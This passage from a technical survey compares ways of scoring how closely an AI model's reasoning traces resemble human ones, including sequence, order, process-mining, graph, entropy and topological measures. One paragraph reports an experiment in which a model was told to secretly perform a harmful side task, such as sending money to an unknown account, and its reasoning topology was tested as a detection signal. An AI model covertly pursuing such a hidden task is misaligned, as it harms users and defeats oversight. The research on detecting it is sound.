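As before, $n$ is the number of steps in the model's trace and $q$ the number in the human's. They note that their software counts a substitution as a deletion plus an insertion, so the example's distance is 2 and its score is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67, the same as with plain edit distance. The distance formula in their appendix counts a substitution as one edit, which would make the score 1 − 1/6 = 0.83.

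When a substitution counts as two edits, the score is ROUGE-L with labels in place of words. If $L$ is the length of the longest series of labels that the two sequences share, then

$$DS=\frac{2L}{n+q}$$

This is the F1 score for precision $L/n$ and recall $L/q$. In the example, the longest shared series is "visual, outside knowledge", so $L$ is 2 and the score is 4/6.

The two versions of edit distance can give different results. If the model gave its steps in reverse, its sequence would be "outside knowledge, visual, visual". Plain edit distance would be 3 and the similarity 0, while DifferenceSequence would be 0.33, because each sequence contains a "visual" step.

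Differences in length also limit the score. A ten-step trace compared with a four-step reference cannot score above 8/14, or 0.57, even if it contains all four of the human's labels in the right order. This matters for Social Genome because its human traces are short. A low DifferenceSequence may therefore mean that a model used evidence in a different order than humans do, or only that it wrote more steps.

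A single labelling error can greatly change the score for short traces. If GPT-4o-mini had wrongly tagged the step about the kitchen as vocal, the example's sequences would be identical and the score would rise from 0.67 to 1. If it had tagged the model's last step as visual, the score would fall to 0.33. Some errors cancel when one labeller tags both traces and makes the same mistake in each. Errors are less likely to cancel in Social Genome, because people tagged the human steps while the models or GPT-4o-mini tagged the model steps.

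Even perfect labels don't capture the content of the steps. Suppose a model wrote "There is a pot on the stove" (visual), "A man is whispering" (vocal) and "People often whisper at night" (outside knowledge). Its DifferenceSequence would be 1, although none of these steps helps explain the woman's reaction. When there are only a few labels, unrelated traces will often share part of a sequence by chance.

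Mathur and colleagues also count how many steps of each kind the two traces share, regardless of order. In the example, the traces share one visual step and one step using outside knowledge, but no vocal step. These counts capture less than a sequence score but are easier to interpret, since they show directly that the model left out the evidence from the woman's voice.

Whole collections of traces call for a different method. ThinkARM looks for short runs of labels, such as Explore followed by Monitor, and computes how much the presence of a run reveals about which group a trace belongs to. The quantity is called mutual information:

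$$I(X;G)=\sum_{x,g}p(x,g)\log\frac{p(x,g)}{p(x)\,p(g)}$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the trace contains the run and 0 if it doesn't, and $g$ is the group. The result is zero if the run is equally common in every group. When Li and colleagues compared the traces of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, with the responses of ordinary models, the run Explore–Monitor had the highest value, 0.251. Some of the difference may be due to length, because a longer trace is more likely to contain any given run. DeepSeek-R1's traces averaged 9,250 tokens, while the responses of GPT-4o, an ordinary model, averaged 690. The same calculation would work with human transcripts as one of the groups.

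### The order of matching steps

Sun and colleagues measure order without labels. Their score adapts Kendall's tau, a statistic for comparing two rankings. The ordinary version takes every pair of items and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Reasoning traces don't fit this formula directly, because a step in one trace may resemble several steps in the other, or none. Sun and colleagues therefore replace definite matches with probabilities.

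They start from the step similarities that go into their content score. In the running example these are the cosines in the first section's table, leaving out the rescaling for different languages. Cubing each similarity increases the gap between strong and weak matches: 0.80 becomes 0.512, while 0.30 becomes 0.027. Dividing each result by the total for its row then makes the row add up to 1:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}^{3}}{\sum_{k}s_{ik}^{3}}$$

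These are the match probabilities for the example:

| | h1: steps back | h2: voice rises | h3: outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1: moves backward | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| m2: in a kitchen | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| m3: signals surprise | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

For each pair of model steps, the probabilities show how likely it is that their human matches come in the same order, in the reverse order, or are one and the same step. For m1 and m3, the chance of the same order is the probability that m1 matches h1 and m3 matches h2 or h3, plus the probability that m1 matches h2 and m3 matches h3. This comes to 0.70. All three pairs, rounded, look like this:

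| Pair | Same order | Reversed | Same human step | Same minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1, m2 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| m1, m3 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| m2, m3 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

The average of the last column is 0.46. The same calculation from the human steps to the model steps gives 0.50, and the order score is the average of these two values, 0.48.

If the model gives its steps in reverse (m3, m2, m1), every pair that was in order is now out of order and vice versa, so the order score drops to −0.48. Step precision stays at 0.60 and step recall at 0.58, because every step keeps its closest match. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern in their test with the trace about Aristotle's laptop. Reversing the steps of the translation changed the order score from 0.960 to −0.964.

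The original example scores only 0.48, although none of its clear matches is out of order. The main reason is that m1 and m2 both point to h1, so that pair adds almost nothing to the total but still counts in the average. Sun and colleagues also define a version that leaves out such ties, which would give 0.85. They prefer to keep the ties because a trace whose steps all match one broad step in the other trace hasn't preserved an order. In a test of this kind of matching, the score with ties included was 0.000.

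The size of the score also depends on the cubing. Without it, the example would score 0.21. Sun and colleagues tried nine alternatives to the cube, which ranked the 18 evaluations in much the same way, with rank correlations of at least 0.85. As with their content score, the order score's rankings are therefore more trustworthy than its absolute values.

A more serious weakness comes from making each row add up to 1. The step about the kitchen resembles nothing in the human trace (its highest cosine is 0.30), but it gets a match probability of 0.93 with h1 because its other similarities are even lower. An irrelevant step can therefore influence the order score as much as a relevant one. When Sun and colleagues replaced the Aristotle trace with an unrelated one about corporate governance, the content score fell almost to zero, but the order score was 0.495, higher than the average for genuine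 pairs of traces in any of their evaluations (0.307 to 0.470).

A high order score therefore means little unless the content score is also reasonably high, and Sun and colleagues advise reading the two together. In one of their examples, a model correctly solved a problem about gas pressure in both Hindi and Russian. Both traces find the initial volume, apply Boyle's law, convert the units and round the result. Their order score is 0.832, but their content score is only 0.269, partly because the Russian trace lists the given data in a separate step while the Hindi one includes them in its calculations.

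### Aligning a trace with a process model

TACReward combines labels with a more flexible notion of order. It borrows from process mining, which studies procedures through records of how people or machines carried them out. To produce a reward for training, it compares the model being trained (the policy) with a stronger model (the teacher), which is DeepSeek-R1 in the main experiments.

The labeller turns both solutions into sequences of activities. An algorithm called the Inductive Miner then converts the policy's sequence into a process model, a diagram of the orders in which the activities may occur. A complete path through the diagram is called a run. If no activity repeats, the only run is the original sequence, but repeated activities can produce loops, which allow runs that the policy never wrote.

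The next stage aligns the teacher's sequence with whichever run fits it best. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a reference trace A–D–B–E–G, in which each letter stands for an activity. One possible alignment is with the run A–B–D–E–G:

| Reference trace | A | D | B | gap | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of the process model | A | gap | B | D | E | G |

The activities A, B, E and G match and cost nothing. The reference trace has D before B, while the run has it after B, so D appears twice, each time opposite a gap. Every gap costs 1, which makes the total 2. A second alignment uses the run A–C–D–E–G:

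| Reference trace | A | gap | D | B | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of the process model | A | C | D | gap | E | G |

This alignment also has a penalty of 2, one for the extra C and one for the missing B. The total is therefore the same whether the steps differ in order, as in the first alignment, or in content, as in this one.

The lowest possible cost determines the fitness:

$$\text{fitness}=1-\frac{\text{cost of the best alignment}}{\text{length of the reference}+\text{length of the shortest run}}$$

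The denominator is the cost of an alignment in which nothing matches. If the process model permits only the two runs shown, the lowest cost is 2 and the fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. If the model permits only one run, fitness is calculated the same way as DifferenceSequence.

Loops make the two scores differ. Applied to the evidence labels in the running example, the procedure turns the policy's "visual, visual, outside knowledge" into a process model with one or more visual steps followed by outside knowledge. Its shortest run has a single visual step. Aligning that run with the human sequence leaves only "vocal" unmatched, so the step about the kitchen no longer lowers the score. The fitness is 1 − 1/5 = 0.80, compared with a DifferenceSequence of 0.67.

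Fitness alone would therefore favour a policy whose process model permits almost any sequence. Precision corrects for this. (The word has a different meaning here from step precision.) At each point in the reference trace, TACReward compares the number of activities that the reference shows there with the number that the process model allows:

$$\text{precision}=\text{average of }\frac{\text{activities seen in the reference}}{\text{activities allowed by the process model}}$$

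In the running example, after the first visual step, the process model can either loop back to another visual step or move on to outside knowledge. A reference trace takes only one of these paths, so the loop lowers precision.

The final score is the F1 of fitness and precision, which can reverse a ranking based on fitness alone. For one competition problem, Lee and colleagues show a solution with a fitness of 0.78 and a precision of 0.20, giving an F1 of 0.32, and another with a fitness of 0.54 and a precision of 0.67, giving an F1 of 0.60. The first solution's process model could reproduce more of the teacher's sequence, but it also allowed much that the teacher did not do.

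These formulas need only a sequence of labels, so they would work unchanged with a human trace in place of the teacher's. The score would then measure how similarly the policy and a person organise their work. Lee and colleagues require the teacher's reasoning to be more mature than the policy's, but the teacher's answer can be wrong. Anyone using human references would have to decide whether to include failed attempts. The labels might also need changing, because DeepSeek-V3.2 must pick one of the 20 activities for every line, so it would label remarks like "Hmm" in a think-aloud transcript as mathematical activities. A polished human solution would avoid that problem, but the policy would then score lower for its false starts.

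Cost is another obstacle. A teacher model can solve every problem in a large training set, but people would have to be paid for a great deal of work to produce traces for the same problems. Where a standard procedure exists, such as the steps a credit analyst should follow in assessing a loan, Lee and colleagues suggest writing the reference from professional knowledge. That reference would come from people, but it would describe how analysts are supposed to work rather than how any of them thinks.

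With several human traces for the same question, it would be more useful to build the process model from them and align the AI model's trace with it. Suppose that one viewer of the video mentions the woman's movement before her voice, and another mentions her voice first. Each then draws on outside knowledge. The Inductive Miner would produce a process model that permits both orders, so a trace in either order would align without any mismatches. If the first viewer's trace were the only reference, a trace that made the same three points but began with the voice would have a DifferenceSequence of 0.67. Its Kendall's tau would be 0.33 if each step matched only its counterpart. Both scores would penalize a difference in order that doesn't affect the argument, because neither observation depends on the other.

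## Measuring how steps depend on one another: trees, graphs and shape

A sequence shows the order of steps but not which steps rely on which. In the human trace of the running example, h3 ("People react this way to unexpected news") relies on both observations before it, because "this way" refers to the woman's movement and voice.

A graph can record these relations. Here, its nodes are the steps, and its edges are arrows from each step to any step that relies on it. The human trace has arrows from h1 and h2 to h3. The model's trace has one arrow, from m1 (the woman moves backward) to m3 (stepping back signals surprise). The step about the kitchen has no arrows because nothing in the argument depends on it.

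If another viewer mentions the voice before the movement, the sequence changes but the graph stays the same. Two traces can also have the same sequence but different graphs. For example, a model without access to the sound might write "She steps back", "So her voice is probably rising" and "A rising voice suggests unexpected news". If it tagged the middle step as vocal, its labels would match the human ones in order. But its arrows would run from the movement to the voice to the interpretation, because the model inferred the voice from the movement.

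In arithmetic, dependencies are often visible in the text. For example, the step "12 − 6 = 6" in a Game of 24 relies on whichever step produced the 12. In ordinary prose, someone has to judge which statements support which, and the early measures relied on people to do this.

### Structures drawn by people

Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, had three trained students explain the answers to 1,840 school science questions. Each explanation in the resulting dataset, EntailmentBank, is a tree, which is a graph where each step feeds into only one later step and everything leads to a single conclusion. The leaves are known facts, which are combined into intermediate conclusions. For example, one step combines the rule that reflective objects reflect light with the fact that a mirror is a reflective object to reach the conclusion that a mirror reflects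 light. The average tree has 7.6 nodes and 3.2 steps.

Dalvi and colleagues score a model's tree by aligning its nodes with those of the human tree, then scoring the leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions separately. A model can therefore get credit for choosing the right facts even if it combines them wrongly. The strictest measure is the share of trees without any error. Their model reached 35% on the easiest version of the task, in which it received exactly the facts that the human tree used.

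Such a strict standard also rejects valid alternatives. Suppose that the step about the mirror belonged to a tree about periscopes (the periscope is an invented addition):

| | Human tree | Alternative tree |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Reflective objects reflect light + a mirror is a reflective object → a mirror reflects light | A periscope contains a mirror + a mirror is a reflective object → a periscope contains a reflective object |
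| Second step | That conclusion + a periscope contains a mirror → a periscope reflects light | That conclusion + reflective objects reflect light → a periscope reflects light |

Both trees use the same three facts and reach the same conclusion by sound steps. The alternative tree would get full marks for its leaves, but its intermediate conclusion and both of its steps differ from those in the human tree.

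Dalvi and colleagues count only the human tree and its valid reorderings as correct, an approximation that they say makes automatic scoring possible. They argue that a model with few facts to choose from is unlikely to find another valid tree. For the hardest version of the task, where the model searches a large collection of facts, they removed the sentences that closely resembled those in the human tree. But the periscope example suggests that even the same facts can be grouped in more than one way, so the 35% may be somewhat too low.

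*EXPLAGRAPHS* (Saha, Yadav and colleagues, 2021) uses less restricted graphs. Its dataset has 3,166 pairs of a belief and an argument for or against it, such as the belief that factory farming should be banned and an argument that it feeds millions. People explained each pair with a graph of three to eight edges. Each node is a phrase of at most three words, and each edge is labelled with a relation from a fixed list, such as "causes" or "desires". In one graph, "factory farming causes food" and "millions desire food" meet at the node "food". About 59% of the graphs branch or merge, so writing them as a single line of steps would lose part of their structure.

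Saha and colleagues compare a model's graph with human ones by matching edges and by graph edit distance. They collected two human graphs for each test question, which makes the result depend a little less on one person's choices. They also check that the graph shows whether the argument supports or opposes the belief. Any graph that shows this passes, even if no annotator thought of it.

They used the same idea to check the human graphs. Three people saw only the belief and the graph, and had to infer the stance or mark the graph as incorrect. At first 67% of the graphs passed, and two rounds of corrections raised this to 90%. People evidently find these graphs hard to draw too, so a model's low score can partly reflect faults in the human graph it is compared with.

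### Graph edit distance

Graph edit distance extends the previous section's edit distance from sequences to graphs. It is the smallest number of edits that turns one graph into another, where an edit adds, removes or relabels a node or an edge. STREET, a 2023 collection of reasoning tasks, bases its graph similarity measure on this distance.

For the running example, let each node carry only its evidence label. The human graph has the nodes visual, vocal and outside knowledge, with arrows from the first two to the third. The model's graph has two visual nodes and one for outside knowledge, with an arrow from one of the visual nodes. Two edits make the graphs identical:

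1. Relabel the kitchen node from visual to vocal.
2. Add an arrow from that node to the one for outside knowledge.

The distance is therefore 2. One way to turn it into a similarity is to divide by the number of nodes and edges in the larger graph, here five, and subtract the result from 1. This gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.60.

The two kinds of edit distance can disagree completely about the other traces described above:

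| Trace compared with the human one | Sequence edit distance | Graph edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original trace | 1 | 2 |
| The human's three points with the voice first | 2 | 0 |
| The trace that guesses the voice from the movement | 0 | 2 |

Unlike exact matching, graph edit distance gives partial credit, but it still penalizes valid alternatives. In the periscope example, we can turn the alternative tree into the human one with five edits by rewriting the intermediate conclusion, removing two arrows and adding two. A shorter way is to keep the arrows, swap the texts of two leaves and rewrite the intermediate conclusion. That takes three edits, so the distance is 3, even though the alternative tree is valid.

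The example also shows why the distance can be slow to compute. A program has to find the pairing of nodes that requires the least editing, which may not be the obvious one. Two graphs with five nodes each allow 120 complete pairings. With ten nodes there are about 3.6 million, and with 20 there are more than two billion billion. Good programs skip most of these, but the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows an exact method that is fast on all large graphs. This doesn't matter for the graphs of Saha and colleagues, which have 5.2 nodes on average. But a long model trace can have hundreds of steps, so researchers would have to approximate the distance or first merge steps into larger units.

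### Building graphs from long traces

Drawing the graphs is also expensive. An EntailmentBank tree took people about 20 minutes, including review, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid hours. Nobody could do this for thousands of traces of several thousand words each. A language model coded think-aloud transcripts for Wurgaft and colleagues far more cheaply, but those transcripts were of people playing the Game of 24, where a coder can tell from the numbers which step uses which result.

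Tan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Reasoning*, build graphs without asking a person or model which steps depend on which. Their program splits a trace at line breaks and sentence ends, computes an embedding for each piece, and groups pieces with similar embeddings. Each group becomes a node, and the arrows follow the trace from one group to the next. If the solver returns to an earlier topic, the path returns to an earlier node and forms a loop. The program counts these loops and measures, among other things, how far apart the nodes are and how densely they are connected.

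This is quick and works on traces of any length, but unlike the arrows in a human-made graph, these arrows show only which topic came next. In the running example, the program would draw an arrow from the woman's movement to the kitchen and another from the kitchen to the interpretation, although the kitchen has nothing to do with either.

The procedure printed by Tan and colleagues also causes a problem by setting the number of groups to 200 or the number of steps, whichever is smaller. A trace with 200 or fewer different steps therefore gets a separate group for each one, and its graph is a straight line however often the solver goes back to an idea. Loops can appear only in longer traces or where steps repeat. This may be one reason the graph measures did badly in the study's main comparison, described below.

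### The Alignment Score

*Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures relations between steps without drawing graphs. Its Alignment Score examines every pair of steps within a trace and compares the resulting pattern with that of a reference trace.

For each pair, an inference model estimates the probability that one step follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The score uses only the entropy of these three probabilities, which measures how undecided the inference model is:

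$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

If the model gives one verdict a probability of 0.90 and the others 0.05 each, the entropy is 0.57. If it considers all three equally likely, the entropy reaches its maximum of 1.58. The entropies for all pairs fill a matrix with one row and one column for each step. A trace of $n$ steps has $n(n-1)/2$ different pairs, so a trace of three steps has three.

The next stage divides each entropy by the total for its trace, so that the values add up to 1. For the running example, with invented entropies, the results might be as follows:

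| Pair of steps | Human entropy | Human share | Model entropy | Model share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Call the human shares **p**, the model's shares **q** and their average **m**. The difference between the two traces is

$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{p}\,\|\,\mathbf{m})+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{q}\,\|\,\mathbf{m}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\mathbf{a}\,\|\,\mathbf{b})=\sum_i a_i\log\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

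KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of shares departs from another. The combination of two such terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The Alignment Score is 100 × (1 − *D*). With logarithms to base 2, *D* is 0.03 in the example and the score is 97, even though one of the model's three steps is about the kitchen. The score would still be 78 if the model's shares were 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, which is very different from the human pattern.

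The formula never compares a model step with a human step, so a model trace can score a perfect 100 against a human trace on an unrelated subject. For example, a sound three-step explanation of how a periscope works would get that score against the human trace about the surprised woman if its steps had entropy shares of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30.

Entropy also doesn't show which label the inference model favored. It is 0.57 whether the probability of 0.90 is for "follows" or "contradicts". A trace that contradicts itself, by stating first that the woman's voice rises and then that it falls, could therefore match a reference whose second step follows from its first. The score also uses only each pair's share of the trace's total entropy, so halving every entropy in a trace doesn't change it. A two-step trace has only one pair, whose share is always 1 unless its entropy is exactly zero, so any two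 such traces score 100 when compared.

Wang, Li and colleagues applied the score to eight models and 1,024 multiple-choice science questions, each with a reference trace of one to four inferences, or "hops". Models wrote the reference traces and people selected them for being correct and well structured, so they reflect human preferences more than human thinking. The prompt also contains a reference trace for the model to imitate, so a high score may partly measure how well the model copies a pattern.

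The models' average scores range from 76.0 for Falcon-7B to 84.0 for DeepSeek-R1, and they rise with the models' results on standard tests. The correlation is 0.88 with a test of competition mathematics and 0.87 with a broad test of knowledge, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. These strong correlations rest on only eight models, and more capable models may also be better at following the example in the prompt. However, GPT-4o-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4o (80.1 against 79.7), although GPT-4o did better on all three tests used for comparison.

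Seven of the eight models scored highest on two-hop questions. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the decline at greater depths mainly to changes of topic between neighbouring steps and to steps that repeat earlier ones. However, the size of the peak has varied a great deal with the version of the study. The first version, which Wang, Li and colleagues released in November 2025, used plain KL divergence and partly different models. GPT-3.5-turbo appears in both versions:

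| GPT-3.5-turbo | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 57.3 | 74.4 | 31.4 |
| Later version | 77.0 | 81.0 | 78.5 |

The later formula stays within fixed limits and works better with shares close to zero. The reference traces may also have changed, so the table cannot show how much each change contributed. The drop between two and three hops has shrunk from 43 points to 2.5, which makes it hard to say how much reasoning depth matters.

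Wang, Li and colleagues sampled several traces for each question to see whether high Alignment Scores go with good explanations. One of their methods takes the most common answer and then picks the trace with the highest score from those that reached it, so the score affects only which explanation comes with the answer. A language model then rated the traces for coherence and readability, and they report that higher Alignment Scores went with better ratings. The method needs a reference trace for the question, so it is a way of studying the score and would be of little help with questions nobody has answered yet.

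### The shape of a trace

Tan and colleagues are mainly interested in a different description of structure, from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies features such as connectedness and holes. They again turn each step into an embedding, but treat the steps as a cloud of points. The distance between two points is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

We can slowly raise a distance threshold and draw a line between any two steps whose distance is within it. Every step starts out alone, then steps join into clumps and the clumps merge until everything is connected. Suppose that the distances in the human trace about the surprised woman are 0.5 between h1 and h3, 0.6 between h1 and h2, and 0.7 between h2 and h3. At a threshold of 0.5, h1 and h3 (the movement and the interpretation) form a clump. At 0.6, h2 (the voice) joins them.

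Lines can also enclose a hole. This takes at least four points, because the method fills in a triangle as soon as all three of its sides exist. Four points form a hole if each is close to two neighbours but far from the point opposite, and the hole lasts until the threshold is high enough for a line to cross it. Tan and colleagues compute 28 numbers, which they call topological features, from the thresholds at which clumps merge and holes open and close. If a trace's steps keep to a few closely related ideas, its clumps would merge at a low threshold. If the steps move away from those ideas and later return, they might leave a large hole.

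These numbers describe a single trace, so Tan and colleagues tested how well they predict a trace's similarity to a human solution. They used 180 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. The human solutions were polished ones by members of the Art of Problem Solving website. Eight models each attempted every problem without seeing the answer.

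To compare a trace with a solution, the study adapts the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find matching stretches in genetic sequences. The algorithm moves through both texts in order. At each point it either pairs the next step from each text, which adds their cosine similarity to a total, or skips a step in one text, which subtracts a fixed penalty. It finds the combination of pairings and skips with the highest total. The alignment score (unrelated to Wang, Li and colleagues' Alignment Score) is the average similarity of the paired steps.

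In the running example, the best route pairs m1 with h1 (0.80), m2 with h2 (0.10) and m3 with h3 (0.70), for a total of 1.60. Skipping both the kitchen (m2) and the woman's voice (h2) would leave 1.50 minus two penalties, so the algorithm pairs them, because even a poor match raises the total. The alignment score is 1.60/3 = 0.53. Coverage, the share of human steps that have a partner, is 100%, although the model never mentions the voice.

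The study describes two versions of the algorithm. The formula in the main text finds the best-matching stretch and ignores the text before and after it, as Smith–Waterman normally does. The procedure in the appendix aligns the texts from beginning to end. Both give the same result in the running example, but they could differ for a long trace that contains the human solution in the middle.

The topological features predicted alignment scores better than the graph measures did. Tan and colleagues report an average R², the share of the variation in scores that a set of measures accounts for, of 0.236 for the topological features and 0.064 for the graph measures. However, 28 features can fit 180 results fairly well by chance. After a correction for the number of features, the averages fell to 0.112 and 0.032, and the topological features were ahead for seven of the eight models. When Tan and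 colleagues combined all 1,440 traces, the corrected figure was 0.069. The features contain some information about similarity to human solutions, but they leave more than nine tenths of the variation unexplained.

The individual effects are small too. The clearest is that traces tended to score higher when half of their clumps had merged sooner, but a one-standard-deviation difference in this threshold changed the predicted score by only 0.018, compared with an average score of 0.43. Traces with holes that opened or closed late tended to score slightly lower. Tan and colleagues take the results to mean that good traces keep to a main line, make short checks and avoid large late detours. They also warn that a hole in the cloud of points need not be a detour in the argument, and that a different encoder or way of splitting the text could create or remove it.

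The conclusion that the features indicate "trace quality" assumes that similarity to a human solution is quality. The regressions do not predict whether the answer was correct, and a sound but unusual proof would count as a poor trace. The features and the alignment scores also come from the same embeddings, so quirks of the encoder could make them appear related.

### Holes between words

Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, object that topological measures based on embeddings depend on the choice of encoder, are hard to interpret, and can lose the order of the steps. Tan and colleagues' version loses the order entirely because it treats the steps as an unordered cloud of points, so shuffling them would leave all 28 features unchanged.

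Their alternative uses no embeddings. It reads a text one sentence at a time and links the words that occur in the same sentence, leaving out very common words. The method resembles Tan and colleagues' except that the position in the text replaces the distance threshold. Consider a short proof about odd squares:

| Sentence | Words it links | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd, square | one line |
| 2 | square, remainder | two lines |
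| 3 | odd, remainder | a triangle with a hole in it |
| 4 | odd, square, remainder | the hole closes |

The hole opens when the text has used each pair of words together but not yet all three. The fourth sentence uses all three together, which closes the hole after one sentence. A text's total persistence is the sum of the lifetimes of all its holes. Kapulkin and Kershaw divide this by the average for 200 random rearrangements of the same words. A result below 1 means the text has fewer or shorter-lived holes than chance would produce, which they call simpler topology. They expect reasoning to have simpler topology than other prose, and good reasoning simpler topology than bad, because an argument tends to bring its ideas together.

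Several experiments fit that expectation. Among 96 older books and stories, mathematics had the lowest median (0.54), followed by philosophy (0.67), history (0.73) and short stories (0.87). When 135 mathematics papers written by OpenAI's systems were compared with human papers from the same fields, the human paper had the simpler topology in 126 pairs (median 0.58 for the human papers and 0.72 for the AI-written ones). Among 48 models that attempted AIME problems, more capable models tended to produce simpler traces (rank correlation −0.44).

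The last experiment used 26 simulated office and household tasks, such as repaying friends after a trip. In half of the runs, the model was also told to secretly carry out a harmful task, such as sending money to an unknown account. In 19 of the 26 tasks, its reasoning had simpler topology when it had no secret task. The experiment used only one model, and Kapulkin and Kershaw have not yet tested how often the measure would raise a false alarm on an individual run.

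None of the experiments measured the quality of reasoning directly. A historian introduces more names and places than a mathematician, and published papers have been edited, so subject matter and style could account for much of the difference. Kapulkin and Kershaw acknowledge this. Their method also treats "step" and "stepping" as unrelated words, which makes a text with varied wording look different from one that repeats its terms.

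The results give some support to the idea that topology reflects how a text is organised, but they do not confirm Tan and colleagues' findings, because a hole between words differs from a hole between embeddings. Tan and colleagues also found that traces scored slightly higher when they had holes over a wider range of thresholds, which does not fit a simple rule that fewer holes are better.

Each method reduces a text to one or more numbers rather than comparing a human trace with a model's step by step. As with the Alignment Score, two texts with the same numbers may have nothing else in common. The word-based measure also needs long texts. In the running example, no two human steps share a word other than "she" or "her". Without those words, neither the trace nor any rearrangement of it has holes, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. The graph at the start of this section shows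 that the interpretation depends on both the movement and the voice, but a reader had to add the arrows.

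## Whether the scores agree with human judgement and sound reasoning

Researchers can test a similarity score by asking people to judge the same texts. Golovneva and colleagues did this for the ROSCOE suite in 2022, with human ratings of model traces from five datasets. Their scores generally matched the ratings more closely than older measures such as ROUGE did. But the raters judged the quality of single traces, such as whether a trace was coherent or contained an error, so a score that matches their ratings may still not show how alike two traces are.

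### Readers comparing pairs of traces

Sun and colleagues asked bilingual volunteers directly how similar the reasoning in pairs of traces was. They used 60 English-Chinese pairs and 60 English-Spanish pairs, all written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and all with correct answers. Four volunteers for each language combination rated the reasoning in the two traces as the same, partially different or substantially different, with at least two volunteers reading each pair. They didn't see any scores and had instructions to ignore differences in wording.

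These are the rank correlations between the readers' ratings and the scores:

| Score | English–Chinese | English–Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step content | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Order of matching steps | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Whole-trace similarity | −0.07 | 0.03 |

Sun and colleagues divided each of the two similarity scores into a low, middle and high third and drew pairs from all nine combinations, so a narrow choice of pairs doesn't explain the near-zero correlations for whole-trace similarity. The gap between the correlations for content and whole-trace similarity was statistically significant in both studies (p = 0.007).

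In the English–Spanish comparison, the average rating on a scale from 0 (substantially different) to 2 (the same) rose from 0.92 in the lowest third of content scores to 1.28 in the middle third and 1.65 in the highest. For whole-trace similarity, the averages from the lowest third to the highest were 1.31, 1.24 and 1.30. When the content score was low, readers mostly attributed the difference to missing steps, uneven division into steps or a different order, and seldom to wording alone.

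As reported above, more than half of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-trace similarity were outside the top quarter for content, and on average 12.4% were in the bottom quarter. Those figures alone can't show which score is wrong, but the readers' ratings support the content score.

The support is modest, however, because a correlation of about 0.4 leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. This is partly because the readers disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.41 for English–Chinese and 0.58 for English–Spanish. Sun and colleagues estimate that the content correlations would be 0.47 and 0.49 without this disagreement. The readers were unpaid volunteers from the researchers' own networks. They compared one model's traces with each other, and nobody in the study compared a model's trace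 with a person's.

Sun and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the readers' instructions and the English–Chinese pairs. On the first round of ratings, its ratings correlated at 0.24 with the readers', compared with 0.42 for the content score. With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance. But GPT-5.6 was clearly too lenient, since it never rated two traces as substantially different. In one pair, one trace ruled out every option of a multiple-choice question in turn, while the other went straight to the answer. The readers rated these as substantially different, but GPT-5.6 rated them as the same.

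### Changing the encoder or the steps

The content score depends on an encoder, so Sun and colleagues recomputed it with two others for three sets of Claude Opus 4.6 traces. One of them, BGE-M3, is also the encoder they use for whole-trace similarity, so the two scores can be compared using the same encoder.

| Encoder for the content score | Top quarter for whole-trace similarity but not for content | Average gap between the two scores |
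|---|---|---|
| LaBSE (original) | 60.0% | 0.207 |
| BGE-M3 | 54.4% | 0.225 |
| MiniLM | 59.6% | 0.125 |

The rankings still disagreed after the change, but the size of the gap was different. The rankings of individual questions were partly preserved, with rank correlations with the original ranking of 0.70 to 0.91 for content and 0.67 to 0.88 for order. The content rankings were least stable for the shortest traces, where a few similarities determine the whole score. The model rankings in Barrios and Jin's encoder test, described earlier, were more stable.

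The evidence on segmentation is less complete. In Sun and colleagues' test with equal numbers of steps, mentioned earlier, the mismatch ranged from 49.5% to 71.0% across 18 evaluations. It fell in 11 and rose in seven, so unequal step counts don't explain it. The test does not show whether dividing the same traces by another rule would change the mismatch. The models were also told to begin each step with a numbered heading, which made the boundaries easier to find than in a transcript of someone thinking aloud, which has no such headings.

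To test whether translation causes the mismatch, Sun and colleagues had two models answer English questions and English paraphrases of them. Between 41.2% and 60.0% of the pairs in the top quarter for whole-trace similarity were still outside the top quarter for content, compared with 50.5% to 64.6% across languages in the same experiment. The problem with whole-trace similarity therefore also occurs within English, though it may be somewhat smaller there.

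### Experts choosing the odd one out

People find it hard to rate similarity consistently on a fixed scale. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAlign*, instead showed experts three texts and asked which one differed most from the others. The texts, which averaged about 140 words, were comments by teachers and language models on transcripts of mathematics lessons or students' essays. Comparing these comments is similar to comparing solution traces, because two teachers can make the same point in quite different words. Ten mathematics educators made 640 choices about the lesson comments, and seven English teachers made 458 about the essay comments.

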